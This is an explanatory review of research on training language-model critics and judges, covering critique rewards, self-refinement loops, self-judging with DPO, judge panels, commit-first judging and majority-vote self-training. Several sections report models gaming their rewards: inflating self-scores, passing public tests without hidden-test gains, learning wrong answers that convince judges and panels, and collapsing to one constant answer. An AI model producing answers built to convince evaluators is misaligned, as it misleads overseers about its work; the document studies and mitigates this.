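*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL, which trains a critic to comment on programs. The critic and the generator both start from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, but CTRL trains only the critic.

1. The generator writes a program.
2. The critic writes several critiques of it. Each contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect.
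3. The generator revises the program separately under each critique.
4. A critique earns 1 if its revision passes all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares critiques of the same program.

Before this stage, the critic imitated critiques that the model had written with access to test results. The critic itself doesn't see those results.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. All figures are percentages of all the problems.

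| Critic | Solved in the end | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained model | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After imitation only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL, one revision | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, five revisions | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

The paper describes the last column as a share of the initially correct programs, but the figures add up only as shares of all problems. Only 7.88% of first drafts were correct, so one revision with CTRL broke about one in nine correct programs. The share was nearly one in four with the untrained critic and nearly two in five with the critic trained by imitation. Almost two-thirds of reinforcement learning's gain over imitation came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest came from fixing more incorrect ones.

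An untrained critic that could read the test results also reached 11.76%, so training the critic made up for not having those results. The gains were smaller on easier problems. The trained critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger generator, from 20.6% to 23.0% on CodeContests, but on a second benchmark GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic's advice.

Reinforcement learning hardly improved the critic's verdicts. On a measure that balances right and wrong programs, they scored 61.2 before training, 68.6 after imitation and 69.1 after reinforcement learning.

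### Critique-RL: paying for the verdict as well

When no tests are available, a critic has to decide whether an answer needs changing before it can give useful advice. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewards based only on the revision don't teach this reliably. They trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on grade-school mathematics with three such rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise.
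- The change in correctness, which is +1 for repairing an answer, −1 for breaking one and 0 for no change.
- 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 otherwise.

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious, so it protected right answers but fixed few wrong ones. They had similar effects because, for any given first answer, they differ only by a constant, which doesn't change how critiques of that answer compare. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, so it fixed more wrong answers but kept putting right ones at risk. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

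None of these rewards depends on the verdict. If the critic calls a correct answer wrong and the generator keeps the answer anyway, the critic gets the same reward as for a correct verdict.

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages, while the generator stays frozen:

1. The critic earns 1 if its verdict on the first answer is correct. Revisions play no part.
2. The critic earns 1 if the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 if its verdict was correct. A KL penalty keeps it close to the critic from the first stage.

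The table compares critics for a 7-billion-parameter generator. "Accuracy" is the percentage of final answers that were right, and "verdicts" is the percentage of first answers that the critic correctly judged to be right or wrong.

| Critic | MATH accuracy | MATH verdicts | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | – | 75.66 | – |
| Imitation only | 51.84 | 67.59 | 78.77 | 79.42 |
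| CTRL's method | 53.86 | 71.42 | 81.35 | 83.44 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 85.20 | 87.72 | 90.43 |

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, Critique-RL scored less than a point higher than CTRL's method, and the critic trained only by imitation made the generator's answers worse.

In experiments with the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, both stages seemed to help modestly. Accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.6% without the first stage, and to 47.3% when the second stage did nothing to preserve the verdicts. The critic's advice seems to have improved too. When the researchers told the models which first answers were wrong, so that verdicts no longer mattered, Critique-RL still produced better revisions than the other methods.

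### Training the generator too

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained both models in a method called ECHO. An agent attempts a task, the critic writes eight critiques of the attempt, and the agent tries again under each. The agent's reward is the score of the new attempt. If the score goes from s₀ to s₁, the critic earns

ln((1.1 − s₀)/(1.1 − s₁))

A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore gives the critic a reward of 0.29, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.15 gives 0.05. The aim is to keep rewarding the critic for small improvements to attempts that are already good. GRPO partly cancels this difference because it compares critiques of the same attempt and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards.

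The table gives scores for Qwen3-4B on online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that require searching (DeepSearch).

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

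On two of the four tasks, training with a frozen critic gave worse results than training without a critic. Li and colleagues attribute this to feedback that no longer fitted the agent's mistakes. But the frozen critic apparently kept its original weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of keeping the critic up to date from the benefit of training it at all.

ECHO relies on scores from each environment. Creative writing and research reports have no such scores, so *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen judge, gpt-oss-120B, instead.

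The judge shouldn't grade critiques in isolation, because the generator may be unable to carry out a critique that scores well. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter generator had to revise a martial-arts story. A critique by a 32-billion-parameter model scored 9.00 out of 10 for quality, and one by an 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.33. The larger model's critique called for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue, and the generator managed only fragments of it. The smaller model's critique was simpler and called for local changes, such as adding a rival. The judge gave the generator 3.50 for following the larger model's critique and 8.75 for following the smaller model's.

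Grading only the revision has a different weakness, because a draft can improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. The judge therefore reads the task, draft, critique and revision together and scores four criteria:

- Validity: the critique identifies a real, important weakness and suggests a workable change.
- Adherence: the revision follows the critique.
- Targeted improvement: the aspect that the critique addressed gets better.
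- Faithfulness: the critique and the revision respect the original instruction.

It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. In each of three rounds, the critic writes four critiques per draft and learns from these scores through GRPO. The updated critic then guides new revisions. A judge that can't see the critiques picks out revisions that are better than their drafts, and DPO trains the generator to prefer them. The generator learns to write the improved version without a critique.

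The table shows how the generator, Qwen3-8B, performed on its own after training with different critics. The HelloBench scores cover only that benchmark's creative text generation tasks, and the last column is the percentage of key points that research reports covered.

| Critic | WritingBench | HelloBench | Key points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 72.33 | 39.14 | 71.93 |
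| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | 50.93 | 73.46 |
| Rewarded for critique quality | 75.18 | 49.75 | 74.19 |
| Rewarded for a better revision | 75.63 | 45.14 | 74.37 |
| Rewarded on the four criteria, then frozen | 75.96 | 53.78 | 75.21 |
| Rewarded on the four criteria, updated each round | 76.72 | 54.62 | 76.14 |

The four-criterion reward did best, but an untrained critic already produced about 70% of the total gain on WritingBench. The form of the rewards may also matter, because the reward for a better revision had only three levels (better, equal or worse). The four critiques of a draft must often have received the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. A ten-point scale produces fewer ties whatever its criteria.

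People saw a clearer benefit from the repeated updates than the benchmark scores suggest. Three annotators compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing their source. The majority preferred the version with repeated updates on 36 prompts and the version with the frozen critic on five. However, the generator trained only once with the frozen critic, on revisions of its original drafts, while with the updated critic it trained three times and wrote new drafts in between. Some of the gain may come from those new drafts. Testing this would require a run with a frozen critic and three generator updates.

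The evidence that the advice itself matters is stronger. Before any generator training, revising with the trained critic's advice raised the WritingBench score by 2.78 points. Revising with no critique raised it by 0.97, and revising with a critique of a different draft raised it by 0.55.

### Advice for a generator that has already improved

A critic seems to work best with the generator it was trained for. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using critics that had been trained for two smaller generators, and its WritingBench score rose by 2.29 and 2.75 points. With a critic trained for Qwen3-8B itself, the gain was 3.63 points. The untrained gpt-oss-120B critic also did better than the two critics trained for smaller generators.

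Training the generator can create a similar mismatch. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to advise an agent partway through answering questions that require several searches. The critic earns reward if the agent's final answer is correct. In one experiment, they trained the agent, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, then froze it and added a critic. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

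| Critic for the trained agent | Searching supplied passages | Searching Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.69 | 19.69 |
| Trained with the original agent | 51.69 | 24.44 |
| Trained with the trained agent | 63.56 | 23.38 |

With supplied passages, the critic trained with the original agent added 2.00 points and the one trained with the improved agent added 13.88. On Wikipedia, the first critic added 4.75 points and the second added 3.69, a difference within the margin of error. The second critic had trained only with supplied passages, so the Wikipedia setting was unfamiliar to it.

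Changing the generator doesn't always make a critic less useful. When passages were supplied, a critic trained with the original 4-billion-parameter agent raised the score of Kimi K3, a much stronger model, from 38.56% to 51.00%. This may be because Kimi K3, which wasn't trained on this task, still made the kinds of mistakes that reinforcement learning had already removed from the smaller agent.

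Polezhaev and colleagues also identify a loophole in rewarding critics this way. On a self-contained problem, the critic can get the most reward by solving the problem and having the generator copy the solution. Its reward then rises even if it hasn't learned to give advice. Critique-RL's mathematics problems are self-contained, so some of its gains could have come from critics that supplied answers. Search tasks limit the loophole because the agent still has to find the evidence.

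### When the scores rise but the essays don't improve

All these critics learned from some measure of the revised answer. A model can also criticise and revise its own work without further training, in which case its own scores may be the only sign that the work is improving.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested such a loop on 23 college application essays, with one model as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the draft and scored it out of 10, and the author then rewrote it. Each draft was also scored by three people with humanities backgrounds, who used the same rubric, and no one saw two versions of the same essay.

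With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human scores rose in the later rounds.

The history of the exchange must have contributed to the inflated scores. When Pan and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model score each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. They suggest that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, but the fresh copy would have had those blind spots too. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was also clear only when the author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds. A simple precaution is therefore to have a judge score the final draft without access to the earlier drafts and comments.

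GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but newer studies have also found that repeated revision can fail to help or do harm:

- In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model transcribed tables and revised its output eight times with a judge's feedback. On financial tables, similarity to the correct version fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and on a second dataset it hardly changed. The fall was just as large without the judge's comments, so they weren't the cause.
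- *FinLFQA* (2025) reports that revising answers to financial questions with self-feedback made them worse for every model tested. Feedback from a 70-billion-parameter model helped a 3-billion-parameter one but not a 1-billion-parameter one.
- *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task was worse than no feedback, and that the damage accumulated. A judge that saw the user's request but not the accompanying constraints did nearly as much harm.
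- Huang (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that repeated self-improvement made models steadily more overconfident. Correcting their confidence after every round worked better than doing so only at the start or the end.

The problem remains when running code replaces the judge if the tests cover only part of the task. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents repeatedly revised programs using a public set of tests, while the researchers kept other tests hidden. After 10 steps, the public score had risen without any gain on the hidden tests in 26.4% of cases, and after 100 steps this figure was 57.8%. Having the agents criticise their own work lowered the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some experiments on GPU code, but it gave no consistent benefit on a second set of tasks and sometimes made the problem worse.

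## When a model learns to convince its judge

GPT-3.5 inflated the scores of its own essays without any change to its weights. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied what happens when a model also trains on its own verdicts. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without a reference solution. Zhou checked whether the answers were correct using an answer key that the model never saw when answering or judging, and that had no effect on training.

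Each iteration worked as follows:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 problems. An answer consists of a final number and a short explanation.
2. The same model, now prompted as a strict grader, scores each answer from 0 to 1. It accepts an answer if the score is at least 0.5.
3. An accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem form a pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the accepted one.

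Zhou switched off the generator's usual reasoning to make the problems hard for it, so it got only about a fifth of them right. The table shows results on 1,319 new problems after two iterations, averaged over three runs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers the judge accepted | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Gap | 0.51 | 0.74 |

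By the end of training, the judge rated 94% of the answers as correct, but only 20% were. More than two-thirds of that gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted far too many wrong answers. In longer runs of five iterations, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

### How large the gap can get

The judge accepts some right answers and some wrong ones. If a is the generator's accuracy, T the judge's true-positive rate and F its false-positive rate, then

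acceptance = a · T + (1 − a) · F

Before training, this gives 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716. Of the answers the judge accepted, 72% (0.515 / 0.716) were wrong. In the one run for which Zhou reports both rates after training, T was still about 0.965, but F had risen to 0.906. J, the difference between them, fell from 0.31 to 0.06. In the model by Rad and colleagues, a J of 0.31 would still lead to slow improvement. But that model assumes random errors, and this generator learned to produce the errors that the judge accepted.

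Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

acceptance − a = (1 − a) · F − a · (1 − T)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. F can't be more than 1 and the second term can't be negative, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. With an accuracy of 0.209, the maximum gap is 0.791, and training brought the gap to 93% of that maximum.

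This bound is true by arithmetic, since no judge can accept more than all of the answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It becomes an empirical claim only when a is the accuracy before training, because it then depends on training not making the generator less accurate. A developer can use the bound to work out the largest possible gap, but not to predict how large the gap will be after training.

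| Setting | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, normal reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

With normal reasoning, the gap was only 0.086. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but few answers were wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were right.

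The most striking result therefore comes from an artificial setting. Zhou treats the missing reasoning as a stand-in for problems at the limit of a model's ability. Results from programming give this some support. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that reasoned normally solved 30% of the problems and accepted its own programs 27.5 percentage points more often than they were right. But that gap existed before any training, and Zhou didn't train a generator with normal reasoning on problems it usually got wrong.

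### Whether the answers or the judge changed

The judge and the generator were the same evolving model, so acceptance could have risen because the judge became more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the judge in its original state and had it score the generator's wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, the frozen judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4B model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8B model and from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14B model. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the wrong answers had become more convincing.

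The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training. They were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, so the generator hadn't simply exploited a preference for length. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs, and the answers in those runs also became longer. The other two runs showed no inflation, so this kind of training doesn't always expose the judge's weaknesses.

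In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the key and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap stayed almost constant. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the verdicts, not from DPO. However, the model learned very little in so short a run, even from perfect rewards, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence against self-judging than the rise in acceptance is.

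Self-judging can work when the judge starts out good enough. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B judged its own solutions to simple integration problems, wrongly accepting about 10% of the incorrect ones and wrongly rejecting about 10% of the correct ones. That gives a J of about 0.8, compared with 0.31 in Zhou's main experiment. The model's true accuracy kept improving, although its false-positive rate rose gradually. Integrals may suit this method because they are easier to check than to find. Differentiating a correct answer gives back the original function.

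In Zhou's tests, a habit of convincing the judge carried over to new problems, but this may not always happen. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions in a few words or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question, and only 9% of the effect appeared on new questions. The form of an answer carried over much more easily. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

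Zhou's generator wrote explanations as well as answers, so it may have learned to explain in a way that makes any wrong answer look sound. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that explanations have this effect without any training. Across 14 judges that handle images as well as text, adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Deliberately persuasive explanations lowered it by 12.5 points, so a generator can mislead a judge without trying to.

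### Larger judges and judges from other families

If the generator had learned only the quirks of one judge, a different judge should catch its mistakes. Zhou gave the same answers to other models, which had no part in the training and stayed fixed. The panel in the last row consists of the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges and accepts an answer only if all three do.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | J, before | After |
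|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Panel of three | 0.438 | 0.552 | 0.311 | 0.086 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. These figures come from the run with the mildest effect, where the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The average over three runs was 65%. The panel accepted only about 64% of the right answers, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

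The Llama judge resisted best, which fits an earlier result. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as solvers and verifiers and found that checking by a model from another family helped more than self-checking. Checking helped less when the solver's and verifier's own solutions were more alike. But the solvers in that study weren't training against the verifiers. When Zhou trained the Qwen generator directly on the Llama judge's verdicts, the gap between acceptance and accuracy still reached 0.40.

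Training on the three-judge panel's verdicts didn't help either. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. The generator also got better at convincing Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel and went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on open-ended requests. An 8-billion-parameter generator trained against a small reasoning judge learned to produce deceptive answers that also scored highly with much larger judges, including GPT-4.1.

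### Why panels share blind spots

Zhou explains the panel's failure by assuming that all the judges respond to a common quality, plausibility. The argument needs three assumptions about wrong answers:

- Plausibility is the only thing that the judges' verdicts have in common.
- As an answer becomes more plausible, no judge becomes less likely to accept it.
- Among equally plausible answers, the judges make their mistakes independently.

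Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and half look implausible, and each of three judges accepts 80% of the plausible ones and 20% of the implausible ones. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept 12.5% (0.5³) of the wrong answers. But all three accept 51.2% (0.8³) of the plausible answers and 0.8% (0.2³) of the implausible ones, which averages 26%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, all three judges accept 51.2% of them.

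The same reasoning applies to majority votes and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept can't cause a rejection. None of these rules can become stricter as the wrong answers become more plausible. The third assumption favours the panel, because any other mistakes the judges shared would make the panel worse. The result depends most on the first assumption, because a judge that carries out its own calculation may reject a wrong answer however plausible it looks. One such judge could be enough to stop a panel that requires agreement from accepting the answer.

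The measurements only partly fit this account. If the three judges had erred independently after training, the panel would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers instead of 55%. Most of the failure therefore came from the individual judges' high error rates. The shared sense of plausibility better explains why those rates all rose together, although the Llama judge's smaller rise suggests that the judges don't respond to exactly the same thing.

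Judges share mistakes even when no generator is training against them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the comparisons, but their remaining mistakes tended to fall in the same places.

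This number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not its accuracy. Adding weaker models to a panel of frontier models roughly doubled its independent evidence, but the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok still had the most accurate majority vote on that test. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones. Cleverer ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

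Judges on a panel can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. The judges in Yue and Vance's study often rejected correct capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers of this kind in the training data. The two models trained on those votes then said "I don't know" for 85% and 95% of the other former states' capitals that they had known. When the researchers blocked that phrase for models trained by single judges, the models gave nearly all of the missing capitals again, so they still had the knowledge.

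### Making the judge answer first

The Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was told to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, and counted the generator's answer as accepted only if the two matched. This method, commit-first judging, lowered the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2% on the 128-problem subset, even though the judge could still see the generator's answer.

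The method works because a wrong answer can now pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. Suppose the judge reaches its answer independently, and let s be its accuracy on the problems that the generator got wrong. Then

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s

The judge solved about 93% of the problems, so the ceiling is about 0.07. The actual rate can be much lower because two models that both get a problem wrong often give different answers. The earlier rate of 0.719 was about ten times the ceiling, so the judge's supposedly independent solution must have followed the answer it was shown.

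Zhou also tried hiding the generator's answer until the judge had solved the problem. On the full test set, the judge then accepted 97% of the right answers and about 1% of the wrong ones. When these verdicts were used as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The method prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat.

The comparison also favors the method. The same small model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a generator, mainly because Zhou had switched off the generator's reasoning. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems for itself could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256, so part of the first judge's advantage may come from longer reasoning. If a generator can reason as well as its judge, its remaining mistakes will tend to be on problems that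 the judge also gets wrong. That lowers s, and the ceiling then offers less protection.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

Zhou tested weaker judges on programming problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. There was no training, but selecting programs by the judge's verdict favors programs that it wrongly accepts, much as training can. The table shows how far the judge's acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded their pass rate on hidden tests.

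| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |

Committing to its own solution first made the smaller judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. It helped the larger judge but left a sizeable gap. Two correct programs can look quite different, so the judge can't check for a match as it can with a number.

A stronger judge can fail in the same way. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026), who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge programs for four small Python tasks. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs over 12 rounds, and the two best programs from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from the judge. Gozel then counted the programs that scored at least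 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Commit-first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading lengths of time from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the other two tasks, the programs were correct from the start, so the search had nothing to exploit. In the interval task, the faulty programs merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), although those intervals don't touch. The ordinary judge identified the line that caused this, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score.

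In the second task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed text that it should have rejected, so commit-first judging rewarded programs with the same fault. In one of the two runs, the final programs had an average score of 0.99 but passed two-thirds of the hidden tests, exactly as many as the judge's solution did.

Gozel suggests an easy precaution: before relying on a judge, have it solve the tasks itself and run its solutions on hidden tests. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the second task in none. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task all three times, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it when it served as an ordinary judge. A judge's general strength is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular task. Opus's perfect judging record on the interval task is also less reassuring, because it depended on committing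 to a correct solution, which Opus managed in only one of the three separate attempts.

Few developers seem to use the method. Gozel found that none of 24 default judge prompts from eight widely used evaluation frameworks required the judge to commit to its own answer first. Nine told the judge to work through the problem while looking at the answer it was grading, much like the instruction under which Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

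## How reward errors build up over many rounds

Zhou's generator convinced its judge within a few iterations, but many loops run for hundreds of updates, and each update changes the model that produces the next reward. The buildup of errors is easiest to follow when the evaluator is a simple vote. The model answers a problem many times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and every answer that matches it gets a reward of 1. There is no judging prompt, so a persuasive explanation doesn't raise the reward, which depends only on whether the model's answers agree with each other.

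### Early gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by voting over 32 answers to each problem, and compared this with training on true labels. They used three sets of mathematics problems for training and others for testing. With two of the training sets, voting did about as well as true labels, and with all three it roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak. Voting can help at first because the most common of 32 answers is right more often than a single answer.

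On the hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about 75% of the level that training on true labels eventually reached. It then collapsed while the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. The same thing happened on a second set, MATH, after more than two passes through the data.

Giving every problem the same answer is an optimal strategy under the reward, since the model then always agrees with itself. The vote can't correct this, because every advantage is zero once all the answers in a group match.

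*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model still reasoned correctly. After 846 updates on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and, on another problem, the top speed of a wheel. Both times, it then gave "0" as its final answer, as it did in all its other attempts, and earned full reward. The vote compares only final answers, so the model gained no reward by using the result it had worked out.

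In these experiments, only models with extra training in mathematics made lasting gains from voting. Llama-3.2-3B also improved if it had first learned to imitate written-out reasoning, and it improved most if it had more pretraining on mathematics as well.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- Stop early. Accuracy peaked at about the same update on every test set, so 1% of the DAPO problems, with labels, was enough to show when to stop.
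- Fix the labels. The original model voted once on each problem, and those labels then stayed the same. Training was stable and did about as well as voting afresh.
- Use easier problems. Training on the third of the problems where the original model agreed with itself most prevented the collapse for three passes through the data.

Training on very few problems was also stable. With only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer to each problem and then stopped changing. The researchers suspect that a steady supply of new problems pushes a model towards giving the same answer to every problem.

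### The self-confirming loop

Voting produces its largest errors when the model is confidently wrong. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle with three measures. Let r be the reward an answer receives and r* the reward it deserves, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- Reward noise is the average of |r − r*|.
- Coupling is 1 minus the average of |r − r̃|, where r̃ is the reward that the model's own answers alone would have produced. If the model's own vote sets the reward, the two are equal and coupling is 1, its maximum.
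- Skew compares under-reward with over-reward. It is the ratio of the first to the second, minus the ratio that random errors would produce, which is a/(1 − a) for a model with accuracy a. A negative value means a drift towards over-reward.

Suppose 60% of the samples give one wrong answer, 30% give the right one and 10% give another wrong one. Majority voting gives the most common answer a reward of 1. A frequency-based reward for an answer equals the share of samples that agree with it.

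| | Share of samples | Deserved reward | Majority reward | Error | Frequency reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 60% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right answer | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Rare wrong answer | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by share | | | | 0.90 | | 0.58 |

Both rules favour the common wrong answer, so its share grows. If it reaches 90% and the other 10% of samples are correct, the average errors rise to 1.00 and 0.90.

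The frequency rule also improves on the majority rule by less than its smaller error suggests, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The common wrong answer's advantage falls only from 0.82 to 0.78, though the right answer's rises from −1.22 to −0.89.

The skew shows up only when problems are pooled. On this problem alone, majority voting gives an under-reward of 0.3 and an over-reward of 0.6. Their ratio is 0.5, close to the 0.43 that random errors would produce. If we add a second problem that the model always gets right, the vote makes no errors on it, so the ratio stays at 0.5. But accuracy over both problems is 65%, so random errors would give a ratio of 1.86.

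To separate the three factors, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with known answers and distorted the true rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. At the same noise level, over-reward, which reinforces wrong answers, did more harm than under-reward, which weakens the push towards right ones. Gupta and Joshi's scores for wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances differed in the same direction. Stronger coupling helped when the majority was right and did harm when it was wrong.

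As a remedy, they take the vote across an ensemble of models, two by default. Each model writes eight answers to a problem, and the pooled answers determine the rewards. As the ensemble becomes more confident, the reward moves from the frequency rule towards the majority rule. When confidence is low, the method trains on fewer of the majority's answers. The two models train on different problems, which keeps their errors from becoming too similar, and the researchers merge the models' weights at the end.

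The table shows average results on six mathematics sets for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on DAPO.

| Source of reward | Right on one attempt (%) | Right at least once in eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| The model's own judgments | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Frequency | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Ensemble | 37.5 | 52.8 |
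| True labels | 38.9 | 55.5 |

The ensemble scored within 1.4 points of training on true labels, though most of its lead over Co-rewarding comes from two sets of AMC competition problems. Frequency-based reward did worse than majority voting. One likely reason is that majority voting makes no errors on problems where the majority is right, but frequency-based reward still does.

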